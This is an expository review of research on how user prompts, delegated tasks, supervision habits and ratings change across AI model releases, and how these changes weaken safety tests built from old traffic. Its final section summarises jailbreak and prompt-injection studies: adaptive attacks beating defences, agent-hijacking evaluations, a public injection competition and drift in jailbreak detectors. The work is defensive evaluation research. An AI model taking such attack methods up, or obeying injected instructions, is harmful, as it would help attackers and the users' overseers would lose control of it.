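Experiments that last 25 minutes can't show whether people keep adjusting how they word requests for months. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) followed 7,955 users through about 140,000 ChatGPT sessions from April 2023 to May 2024. The sessions came from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They divided each session's opening message into the task and the wording around it, such as "please", "can you" or an instruction to play a role.

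Long-term users settled on two to four ways of asking after roughly five sessions, though they kept bringing new kinds of task, about two for every three sessions. The ways they settled on depended heavily on how they began. People who wrote "please" in any of their first five sessions used it in 29% of later sessions, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Users did not converge on a shared style, which they might have done if they had all learned the same thing about what works.

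People who had settled into a way of wording requests to one model often changed it when they tried a newer one, which made their old wording a weaker guide to their new wording. WildChat offers a natural test because it added GPT-4 alongside GPT-3.5 in October 2023, with the same interface. Zhu and colleagues found 246 people who had used GPT-3.5 and then tried GPT-4, with more than three sessions on each. They measured differences in wording on a scale where 0 means identical. A person's last few requests to GPT-3.5 mostly scored close to 0 when compared with one another. The same person's first few requests to GPT-4 typically differed from those by 0.1 to 0.2, about as much as a new user's first attempts differ from one another.

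Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a return to exploration, but they say their data can't support causal claims. The 246 people chose to switch, and some may have done so because they had a new kind of work that called for different wording anyway. The study also compares distances within one short run of sessions with distances between two runs, which would probably be somewhat larger even for someone who never switched. A stronger test would compare the switchers with people who stayed on GPT-3.5 over the same weeks.

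The finding fits the randomised experiments, in which people wrote differently for a newer model even though nobody had told them it was newer. If it holds more widely, the wording of requests is unusually settled in a model's last months and will be more varied in its successor's first weeks.

### Differences over time, between groups and between regions

Larger studies compare whole collections of prompts instead of following individual users. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* also draws on WildChat, and measures how much a model's performance drops when the prompts it receives differ from those it was trained on. Its method, LENS, compares prompts from different periods, groups of users (divided by when they first appeared and how heavily they used the service) and nine regions, including California, Paris and Tokyo.

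LENS measures harm by a *loss rate*. For example, the researchers trained one copy of a small model on prompts and answers from months 0 to 3, and another, the "oracle", on data from months 0 to 7. Both then answered unseen prompts from month 7, and GPT-4o chose the better answer. The loss rate is the share of these comparisons that the first model lost, with ties not counted as losses.

| What differs between training and test prompts | Similarity of prompts (random split: 0.96) | Loss rate | Win rate |
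|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The headline loss rate of 73% is an average of very different figures. The loss rate between periods was 44%, which indicates only a small disadvantage, since two equally good models would each have lost about 41% of those contests. The disadvantage between user groups and between regions was very large. The similarity scores don't predict this pattern, since prompts from different user groups were slightly more alike than prompts from different periods.

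The study's design may explain part of the contrast. In the comparisons over time, the oracle trained on a sample from all months up to the test month, so a lot of its data was as old as the other model's. In the other comparisons, the oracle trained only on data from the group or region being tested. The training answers also came from whichever OpenAI model each person had used, so some oracles may have done better because they learned from better answers, not because their prompts were more suitable.

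LENS shows what happens when a small model learns from the wrong prompts. A replay uses old prompts to test a model that has learned from many sources, so none of these loss rates is an error rate for replay. The results do suggest that who writes the prompts can matter more than when they are written. A release that attracts different people could therefore hurt a forecast more than several months of gradual change among existing users.

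### Longer prompts or shorter ones?

The LENS researchers also read 30 pairs of earlier and later prompts, chosen to show the contrast between periods. The later prompts tended to be longer and more structured, with explicit instructions about format. *How to Do Things with Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) found nearly the opposite over a longer period. It compared 1,000 English prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared publicly.

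The share of requests to carry out a task that named the action fell from 62.9% to 48.0%. In 2023 someone might have written "translate this to English", and in 2025 just "to English", or pasted the text with no instruction. The share of requests that included markers of politeness fell from 16.2% to 10.9%.

Follow-up messages such as "try again" often leave the action unstated, and they were more common in the 2025 sample, but this explains very little of the fall. If opening messages and follow-ups had each stated the action as often as they did in 2023, the growth in follow-ups would have lowered the overall share by only about 0.6 percentage points, out of a total fall of 14.9. In opening messages alone, the share fell from 67.6% to 55.4%.

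Šekrst and Karlić suggest that people have learned how much ChatGPT can infer. If so, this could affect safety tests as well as the style of requests. Someone who pastes a list of files into a coding agent without saying what to do with them leaves the agent to decide whether deleting any is acceptable. A test set of older, more explicit requests would require fewer such decisions.

The two studies may both be right about different groups of users, and an average over all users could hide opposite trends in those groups. Šekrst and Karlić expect technical users to write longer and more explicit prompts as they gain skill, and a small preliminary sample associated with an online community that discusses prompting showed signs of this.

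### Why before-and-after comparisons are not enough

Neither LENS nor the comparison of 2023 with 2025 can separate response shift from background drift, and the user base was changing as well.

A change in who uses the model can look exactly like adaptation. Suppose that people who used ChatGPT in 2023 name the action in 65% of their requests, while people who arrive later do so in 45%. If the newcomers make three quarters of the requests by 2025, the overall share falls from 65% to 50%, even though nobody has changed how they write. Šekrst and Karlić acknowledge that their design can't distinguish this from adaptation.

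*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) grouped users in a large log of Bing Copilot, Microsoft's search chatbot, by the date of their first conversation. The trends across the whole population reflected differences between people who had started at different times rather than changes within individual users. A developer who mistook those trends for learning would expect existing users to keep changing, but the next change might depend on who signs up.

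The wording of requests can change because existing users learn or because new people join. The difference may not matter for a forecast of the overall failure rate, but it matters for deciding how to respond. If existing users adapt to each release, the developer can give some of them early access and see how they write, though this won't show how people who haven't joined yet will write.

Following the same people over time removes the effect of newcomers but not of drift. Of the studies above, only the experiments by Jahani and colleagues removed both effects, because they included a comparison group that used the old model over the same period.

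### Users' standards change too

So far, the measure of quality has stayed fixed while the prompts changed. Developers also rely on users' judgements, such as ratings of replies, to train models and to check how a release is doing. If users become harder to please as models improve, the same reply will earn a lower rating later.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested this with votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website. Users there write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one, a tie or "both are bad". The study analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions were fixed, either dated releases from a company or models with published weights.

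For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Fourteen pairs received many votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The rise also appears when each voter is compared only with their own earlier votes, at 1.90 points a month, so newcomers alone do not explain it. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. The rise therefore came both from existing voters becoming harsher and from harsher voters joining, whereas in the Bing Copilot data differences between groups of users dominated.

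Harder or differently worded prompts are the obvious alternative explanation for the rise. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for language, difficulty, length and other recorded features of the prompts, the rise was barely different, at 1.57 points a month. It was still 1.30 on easy English prompts with a single exchange. But the voting log doesn't include the text of the prompts, so they couldn't hold the wording fixed. They also can't tell whether voters wanted better answers or had become better at noticing flaws.

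Relative judgements were much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. People still agreed about which answer was better, but they became less willing to call either one acceptable.

For a developer, this means that the rating on an old conversation depends on users' standards at the time. Across the whole site, models improved so much between May 2023 and August 2024 that an average model from the last month would be expected to score 78% against an average one from the first. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last. Anyone judging by that share alone would have concluded that the models had not improved. In a four-cell comparison, ratings collected in different years would mix the effect of changing standards with the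 effects of the model and its traffic.

Developers can correct for much of this by keeping some unchanged models in the comparison. Chen and colleagues found that 17 of the 18 models with enough votes appeared to get significantly worse. They estimated the monthly rise from pairs that did not include a given model, then subtracted it from that model's results. This reduced the average apparent decline from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The votes were about general quality, so it is unknown whether people's judgements of what is harmful or dishonest shift in the same way.

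## How users change the tasks they bring and the supervision they give

When a model improves, people can change which tasks they bring and how closely they watch it work, as well as how they word requests for the same tasks. Changes in tasks and supervision matter most for agents, because an agent can act on a mistake before anyone reads its reply.

### Why harder work arrives late

Delegating a task to an agent saves time only if the agent usually succeeds. Suppose a database migration takes a developer 20 hours by hand, while describing it to an agent and checking the result takes 4 hours. If the agent fails, the developer spends 10 hours on repairs and still has to do the migration. A developer who thinks the agent fails 70% of the time expects delegation to take 4 + 0.7 × 30 = 25 hours, and does the work by hand. A developer who thinks it fails 30% of the time expects delegation to take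 13 hours, and uses the agent.

The developer acts on their belief about how often the model fails. Someone who has stopped giving it migrations gets no evidence that a new version has become good at them, so the belief can stay out of date for weeks. People also have less reason to check the model's work as failures become rarer, because an hour of checking catches fewer of them.

Melas-Kyriazi's *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* reports evidence of such a delay from a study by the code editor Cursor and Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago. The study covered developers at 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026, a period that included the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Average weekly messages per user rose by 44%. Messages classed as low in complexity rose by 22%, and those classed as high rose by 68%. Developers first did more work of the same difficulty,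 then moved on to harder work after 4 to 6 weeks. The researchers suggest this delay occurs because developers need time to discover what a better model can do, and firms need time to reorganise their work around it.

The growth also varied by type of work. Requests for documentation rose by 62% and for code review by 51%, but requests for interface design and styling rose by only 15%. Melas-Kyriazi attributes the difference to the code that agents had already written, which somebody then had to document, understand and review. If so, some of the requests users make in one month result from what a model produced the month before.

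These figures imply a fairly small change in the mix of messages. If every message was either low or high in complexity, and all the figures are per user, the high-complexity share rose from about 48% to 56%. If a model fails five times as often on complex messages, a replay of the earliest traffic would underestimate its later failure rate by about a tenth. That is far less than in the invented example where migrations grew from 5% of the work to 30%. But failures per user would rise by about 60%, mostly because people send more messages, and a forecast of the failure rate doesn't cover that increase.

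The study warrants some caution because Cursor sells the product whose use it measured, and has repeated the 44% and 68% figures in promoting a council for finance chiefs. The published summary describes no comparison group that kept the older models. Most of the growth in complex messages came in the last six weeks, around when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Some of it may be a quick response to that model instead of a slow response to the earlier two, and some may be a shift in use after the holidays.

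### Little change in the first week

A better test would take a model away from people at a time nobody had chosen for research. This happened in June 2026, when a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, starting three days after its release. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used public pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) to track 297 developers who had used the model before the cutoff.

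When Fable 5 was suspended, these developers switched models abruptly, but their work changed much less. Among their pull requests that credited Claude, 82% named Fable 5 before the suspension and fewer than 1% during it, when most named the weaker Opus 4.8. Of all their pull requests, those with titles announcing a new feature made up 26.9% in the three days with Fable 5, 22.5% during the suspension and 20.6% after access returned. If developers had been saving new features for the better model, that share should have risen again when access returned, but it kept falling.

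Three days is too short to learn what a model can do, so the suspension is weak evidence about slower changes. Hua also compared developers' work in the week before and the week after they switched to a new Claude model, using developers who did not switch as a control. The length of their descriptions, the number of files mentioned and the share of new features all stayed about the same. Hua concludes that developers did not give the new models harder tasks. This is sound for the first week, but the change that Cursor reported would not have started by then.

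In the week after switching, however, developers opened 74.5% of their pull requests in their own repositories (stores of code), up from 64.3% the week before. Perhaps people try a new model on their own projects before trusting it with anyone else's. If so, a model's first week of use includes less work where a mistake would affect other people.

The first week of traffic is therefore too early to check a forecast, but after a longer wait the next model may already be out. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026 and Opus 4.8 six weeks later, on 28 May. If users take 4 to 6 weeks to start bringing harder work to a new model, they would only just have started doing so with Opus 4.7 when Opus 4.8 came out. A test set drawn from Opus 4.7's traffic would then consist largely of work that people had learned to give to earlier models.

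### Longer and more valuable tasks

The changes are much larger over several months. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. A language model classified each session as one of nine kinds of work.

| Share of Claude Code sessions | October 2025 | April 2026 |
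|---|---|---|
| Fixing broken code | 33% | 19% |
| Operating software (deploying, configuring, monitoring) | 14% | 21% |
| Writing documents and analysing data | about 10% | about 20% |

Operating software can be riskier than fixing it, because a bad command to a running system can take effect at once, while a bad fix often fails a test before it reaches anybody. A safety test drawn from October's sessions would contain too little operating work, though the developer could correct for that by giving each such session more weight.

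The tasks also changed within each kind of work. Anthropic estimated what each session's work would have cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average rose by 27%, with rises of 43% for building new software, 34% for operating software and 32% for fixing it. Anthropic considers the prices too coarse to take literally but useful for comparing tasks over time. If harmful mistakes become more likely or more serious as a task's value rises, reweighting by kind of work will not correct the test, because an October session labelled "building" would still represent a more valuable one in April.

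Some of the new work may have no earlier counterpart. Developers quoted in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) describe larger refactors and projects, as well as tasks they could always have done but had never started. Neither logs of what people gave the old agent nor records of what they did by hand can contain this work.

OpenAI observed a similar trend among users of Codex, its agent for coding and other work. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) had a language model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the monthly share of individual users who sent at least one request estimated at more than eight hours rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. The share who sent at least one estimated at an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

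Counting people who sent at least one such request exaggerates the change in the typical request, because people who send more requests have more chances to send a large one. If the share of requests that large stayed at 1 in 500, about 2% of people who sent 10 requests would send at least one, compared with 26% of people who sent 150. Greater use could explain the whole increase only if people were sending about fifteen times as many requests, so the tasks themselves have probably become larger too. The estimates come from a small sample of users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data, and they do not separate newcomers from people who changed their habits.

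Larger tasks usually mean longer runs, which give an agent more chances to do harm. If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing damage, about 1 in 1,000 runs of 10 actions will cause damage, as will about 1 in 100 runs of 100 actions. In Anthropic's data, each prompt led to around 10 actions on average and sometimes to more than 100. A replay that grades only the next reply could measure the risk of each action perfectly and still be a poor measure of the risk of each task, especially if an early mistake makes later ones more likely.

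Johnston and colleagues also found that users were more than twice as likely to ask for over an hour's work in the first message of a Codex conversation as in the fourth. Later messages tend to refine what came before. A test whose prefixes mostly end late in a conversation will therefore contain fewer of the large requests that start a long run.

Neither company's study compares users of a new model with similar people who kept the old one. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of 564 developers at one company, has a similar limitation. It could not separate the effects of successive models from the effects of time, because other things changed at the same time as each release.

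### Choosing which model gets the work

A new model's traffic also depends on which other models people can use. Anthropic reported in its March 2026 Economic Index that paying users of its chat product chose the expensive Opus models over cheaper ones for 55% of computing tasks and 45% of educational ones. Among developers using Anthropic's programming interface, the choice of model depended about twice as strongly on the value of the task as it did among chat users.

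This sorting affects a safety test in two ways. A test drawn from the predecessor's own log lacks the work that people were giving to a stronger or cheaper alternative. If the developer then withdraws that alternative, users have to take that work elsewhere, which can change the successor's traffic even if nobody has changed their opinion of the successor. The suspension of Fable 5 was an extreme case. After access returned, its former users named it in only 27% of their pull requests that credited Claude. Temporary limits on its use and the release of another model may both have contributed.

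### Experienced users and the people who join later

Each user also gains experience. Anthropic compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with more recent users. The longer-standing users were 7 percentage points more likely to be using it for work, and their requests needed more education to understand. Claude rated their conversations as successful more often. The difference was about 5 points overall, 3 points when both groups brought the same narrowly defined task, and 4 points after further adjustment for the model, the type of use and the country.

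Early users may have a higher success rate because they have learned from experience. The comparison within tasks supports this, since choosing easier work doesn't fully explain the higher rate. But early users may have been different from the start. Programmers, for example, were more likely to sign up early. The comparison also leaves out everyone who tried Claude and stopped.

Survivorship alone can produce a large difference. Suppose 50 people sign up to do difficult work and 50 to ask about sports results. After six months, 40 of the first group and 10 of the second remain. The share doing difficult work has risen from 50% to 80% without anyone learning anything. Because Anthropic compared different people at one time instead of following the same people over time, it can't rule out survivorship.

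If experienced users bring harder tasks because they have learned from using the model, this year's newcomers will bring harder tasks next year, and a developer can estimate which ones from what experienced users do now. That estimate could be wrong if early users were different from the start, because newcomers may then keep asking about sports.

As a model gains users, the average task can become simpler even while some people bring more ambitious ones. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the education needed to understand the average request on Claude.ai fell from 12.2 years to 11.9, and the estimated wage for the work fell from $49.30 an hour to $47.90. Some of this decline came from casual newcomers and from coding work moving to other Anthropic products. If failures are more common on harder work, replaying November's chats might have overestimated February's failure rate.

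### From approving actions to interrupting them

By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can choose to approve everything automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by their 750th session. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns (the work between one user message and the next pause), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

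Anthropic interprets this as users moving, with experience, from inspecting each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong. That is reasonable, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they bring harder tasks. The survivorship problem applies here too, since only people who like the product reach 750 sessions.

Interrupting an agent and approving its actions in advance protect against different mistakes. A user can interrupt an agent that has been following the wrong approach for ten minutes, but a command can delete a folder in a fraction of a second, so only approval in advance would prevent that.

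Suppose that users who approve each action catch 90% of harmful ones, and that users on automatic approval catch none in time. If 20% of sessions run on automatic approval, 28% of the agent's attempted harmful actions go ahead. If that share rises to 40% with the successor, 46% go ahead, and the successor would have to attempt 39% fewer harmful actions to keep the damage constant. A replay can measure how often the successor attempts them, but the old log reflects how users approved actions when it was recorded.

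Supervision also varies with the task. On the programming interface, Anthropic estimates that a human was involved in 87% of the simplest actions, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of the most complex. So users who hand over harder work may supervise less overall, even if they supervise each kind of task as much as before. Both percentages are probably too high, because the classifier sometimes counted a human as involved when none was.

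The agent does some of the checking itself by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. When it stopped, it was seeking approval before acting 11% of the time. Users who expect an agent to ask may safely leave it alone, until a new version asks less often. Replaying past sessions with the new version can show whether it still asks at the same points, but not how much users have come to rely on its questions.

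These habits depend on the user's experience as well as on the model. A person could reach 750 sessions, and trust the agent more, even if the developer never released another version. That part of the change is background drift, which can make an old test set outdated even without a new model. The rest is response shift, because it depends on how the model behaves. People presumably would not keep approving an agent's actions if it often did damage.

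### Smooth growth and a stable median

Anthropic found that the longest turns in Claude Code grew smoothly across model releases. The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only 1 turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. If users had responded strongly and immediately to each release, it would have jumped on release days. Anthropic concludes that greater ability can't be the only cause of the rise, and that users had been giving existing models less independence than those models could handle.

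Smooth growth is good evidence against an immediate response but not against a delayed one. If some people discover a better model in its second week and others in its eighth, their combined response will be a gradual rise. Cursor's delay of 4 to 6 weeks would produce roughly this pattern when releases are close together. The product was also improving daily, and faster models can finish the same work in less time, which would hide some of the growth in task size.

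Most turns stayed about the same length. The median remained between 40 and 55 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was fairly stable. This is evidence that tests built from old traffic remain useful, at least for failures spread evenly over ordinary work. It is weaker evidence for failures that occur mainly in very long runs. A random sample of 10,000 turns would include only about 10 from the longest 0.1%, so a developer who cares about long runs has to sample them deliberately.

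The trend reversed in mid-January, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and the new users were less likely to give the agent full freedom. People were also returning from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. Anthropic thinks both probably contributed, along with causes it hasn't identified. A developer who had extended the autumn trend into February would have wrongly expected longer turns.

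A small group of heavy users can keep changing while the typical user does not. Johnston and colleagues found that in June 2026, 64% of individual Codex users never had two agents working at once during a week. Inside OpenAI, only 11% of users never did, and nearly 29% had five or more running at some point. Cursor reports a similar gap among its customers. Of those it ranks as most engaged, 86.6% started a conversation while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of those between the median and the top tenth.

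Someone who manages five agents has less time to watch each one. If that person also interrupts agents when something looks wrong, instead of approving actions beforehand, an agent may finish a harmful series of actions before the person checks on it. A safety test in which a simulated user reads every step would make such work look safer than it is.

The gap between OpenAI's staff and its customers also shows how much use depends on people's circumstances. Johnston and colleagues argue that if adoption depended only on what a model could do, use would look similar wherever the same model was available. OpenAI's employees have training, unlimited use and colleagues who know the models well. A developer can treat employees like these as an early sample of how others may work later, although OpenAI's research and engineering tasks will never resemble everyone else's.

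### When people will not go back

The change in expectations has also disrupted an experiment on how AI tools affect productivity. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source programmers in early 2025. Tasks took them 19% longer when they could use AI. METR (2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. As before, developers described each task in advance, and METR then randomly assigned it to be done with or without AI.

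This time the tasks in the trial were not a fair sample. Between 30% and 50% of the developers surveyed said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that an agent could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Other developers declined to take part. Some were less likely to finish tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably contributed, but it believes higher expectations of AI were the main cause.

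For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, the estimate was 4% less. METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because developers did not submit the tasks where they expected AI to help most. Random assignment worked as intended, but it could make the comparison fair only for the tasks that developers submitted.

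People's expectations of an AI tool determine which tasks researchers see. A log of a weak model's traffic leaves out tasks that people thought the model couldn't do. METR's trial had the opposite gap, since it lacked tasks that people no longer wanted to do without AI.

The same problem could affect experiments that randomly assign users to an old or a new model. If people know they may get the old one, they may save their most ambitious work for another product, and the experiment would then underestimate how much the new model changes the tasks people bring. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, trials that assign each person to one condition for all their work, and trials with fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would stop people from holding work back, but they would also stop people from choosing their tasks, and a study of response shift needs to observe that choice.

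## How attackers concentrate on the current version's weak points

Ordinary users can take weeks to find out what a new model does well, but attackers find its weak points sooner because they look for them deliberately. Many use *jailbreaks*, which are requests worded to get help that the model was trained to refuse. Others use prompt injection, hiding instructions in material that an agent reads.

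An attacker usually learns quickly whether an attempt has worked. They can change a few words and try again, keep whatever succeeds and post it where other people will copy it. Once an update stops an attack, they have little reason to keep using it. Ordinary users tend to repeat tasks that the model does well, but attackers repeat inputs that make it fail, which moves the deployment distribution towards the inputs on which the model fails most. A replay can overestimate or underestimate how often a new model will fail when ordinary users respond to it, but will nearly always underestimate this when attackers respond.

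### From spam filters to strategic classification

Researchers first studied this problem in spam filtering. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) pointed out that methods for handling ordinary drift do not solve it, because they assume the data changes independently of the filter. They modelled the filter and the spammer as players in a game. The filter scores each message by its words, and the spammer can add up to 20 words typical of legitimate mail.

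On a collection that included 481 spam messages, a standard filter missed 94 before the spammer responded and all 481 afterwards. A filter that allowed for the spammer's likely changes missed only 93. This filter had a large advantage, since it was given the spammer's costs and the spammer did not know that the filter had changed.

When spammers and the filter both kept adjusting, the filter's performance never settled. The filter came to treat the words spammers added as signs of spam, so spammers dropped them. It then began to treat those words as harmless again, and spammers went back to them. An attack that has disappeared from recent traffic can therefore start working again, which is one reason to keep old attacks in a test set.

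Dalvi and colleagues assumed that spammers know exactly how the filter works. A year later, in *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called this assumption unrealistic and showed that attackers can learn enough about some simple filters to evade them.

People may adapt to a classifier without intending to attack it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that selects pupils partly by the number of books in their parents' home, because that number correlates with success at school. Parents who know this can buy an attic full of unread books. In the formal game, one player publishes a classifier, and the other changes their input whenever the benefit of being accepted exceeds the cost of the change. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) treats this game as a special case of performative prediction.

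Suppose a place at the school is worth £200 to a family and books cost £5 each. A family will buy up to 39 books to get in. If the school requires 100 books, it will admit every family that started with at least 61. If it requires 139, it will admit only families that started with at least 100, but many of them will have to buy books they don't want.

The school can correct for gaming in this way only because it knows what books cost. The developer of a language model seldom knows how long it takes an attacker to reword a request, and it may take only a few minutes. Attackers do face one limit, because a reworded request is useful to them only if the answer is still what they wanted. Dalvi and colleagues noted a similar limit for spam, where a spammer won't change a message so much that it no longer sells the product.

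### An update that stops nine attacks out of ten

Suppose attackers use ten families of attack equally often, and each succeeds half the time. An update stops nine families completely and leaves the tenth unchanged. The overall success rate now depends on how attackers divide their attempts among the families.

| Attempts after the update | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Spread equally over the ten families, as before | 5% |
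| Half moved to the tenth family, the rest spread as before | 27.5% |
| All moved to the tenth family | 50% |

Replaying the old attacks gives a success rate of 5%. In the middle row, half of the attempts succeed 50% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, for an average of 27.5%. If every attacker moves to the tenth family, they succeed as often as they did before the update, even though the replay correctly shows that the old attacks' success rate fell by nine tenths.

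Attackers move much faster when they share what works. Someone who picks families at random would need 20 attempts, on average, to get a first success after the update, but anyone they told about the family that worked would need only 2.

The developer could have anticipated the 50% by reporting each family's success rate separately and looking at the highest. This method covers only families already in the log, so it would miss an eleventh that attackers invent later.

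A small number of attackers can also distort a forecast of a model's overall failure rate. Suppose 1% of requests are attacks, and the model fails on 0.05% of the rest. If 5% of attacks succeed, the overall failure rate is about 0.10%. If attackers' success rate then rises to 50%, the overall failure rate rises to about 0.55%. A forecast based on the earlier rate would be too low by a factor of more than five, even though the other 99% of requests had not changed.

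### Old attacks and attacks made for the new version

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured such a gap on a real model. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of agents running on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024. The upgraded model resisted earlier prompt injections much better than the previous version had. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks specifically for it on some tasks in a simulated workplace and tested them on others.

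The strongest old attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings. A test limited to the old attacks would have correctly shown an improvement but missed most of the remaining weakness. To show whether the upgrade helped against attackers who adapt, CAISI would also need the previous version's failure rate on the new attacks.

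Attackers also succeed more often when they can retry. On five harmful tasks, CAISI's average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would almost always have been enough. Repeated attempts must therefore have been much less effective on some tasks than on others, so an average success rate per attempt is a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do.

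*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found an even larger gap when it tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The papers introducing most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks that Nasr and colleagues adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

Three of the 12 defences had trained a model on examples of attacks. Against one of these models, 2% of a standard set of attacks succeeded, compared with 96% of attacks adapted to it. This is strong evidence against the idea, which safety training often encourages, that a model that has learned to resist known attacks will also resist attacks designed later.

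Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, so they gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and these rates don't predict what happens in ordinary use. The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks can also be much smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the best fixed attack with the best adaptive one for each of several defences. On one small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On another, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Both results come from 40 cases chosen because the models were vulnerable to them.

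A public competition better shows what many different people can find. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 272,000 attempted attacks by 464 participants against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then ran 2,679 successful attacks against every model.

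Whether a saved attack worked on other models depended on which model it had originally beaten. None of the saved attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. If versions of one model follow the same pattern, attacks that worked on a weak predecessor will be a poor test of a much stronger successor, because they will mostly fail whether or not the successor has serious weaknesses of its own.

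In a direct comparison of two versions, the saved attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition. Gemini 3 Pro was probably more robust, but the test favoured it because some of the attacks had been saved because they worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while no participant had looked for Gemini 3 Pro's weak points.

Selecting attacks for their success can also make a successor look better than it is, because many attacks work only some of the time. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, a good share failed. A developer who collects successful attacks from a log and runs them only on the successor would therefore see an apparent improvement even if the two models were identical. Rerunning the attacks on both versions avoids this error, but the test still covers only the predecessor's weak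 points.

Those weak points can differ a great deal between versions. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used automated attacks to test three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed disguises succeeded at most 0.2% of the time on the two models tested with them, while the strongest adaptive method succeeded between 5% and 9% of the time on each of the three. Attacks that asked for help exploiting software flaws succeeded 21.9% of the time on Opus 4.8 and never on the other two. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation, where attacks succeeded 45.6% of the time. A test set of successful attacks on Opus 4.8 would have overweighted problems largely fixed in the later models and underweighted the newest model's worst one.

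### How quickly a detector goes out of date

Many companies also use a *detector*, a separate model that reads each request and blocks suspected jailbreaks. A developer can retrain a detector much more often than the main model. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly a detector goes out of date and how much retraining helps.

Their dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, dated from February to December 2023. The harmless requests come from WildChat, and about 900 of the jailbreaks come from online forums and prompt-sharing sites. The other 3,000 are partly simulated. For each day, the researchers drew ten jailbreaks from a set of 76 taken from a website where users voted for those that worked. Half the draws favoured the jailbreaks with the most votes, as a novice might, and half favoured those gaining votes fastest, as an experienced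 attacker might.

The researchers trained a detector on the first month of data and then left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. When set to block only 1 in 1,000 harmless requests, it caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the test period. Retraining it every week raised this to 99.7%, whether the new training data had correct human labels or the detector's own labels.

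Retraining the detector on its own verdicts worked because popular jailbreaks changed slowly, so it could recognise most new ones and learn from them. This method also needed enough labelled data at the start. With one week of labelled data instead of a month, and a limit of 3 harmless requests blocked per 1,000, the detector caught 97.3% of jailbreaks when it was retrained weekly. When it was retrained every two months, it caught 95.5%, the same as a detector that was never retrained.

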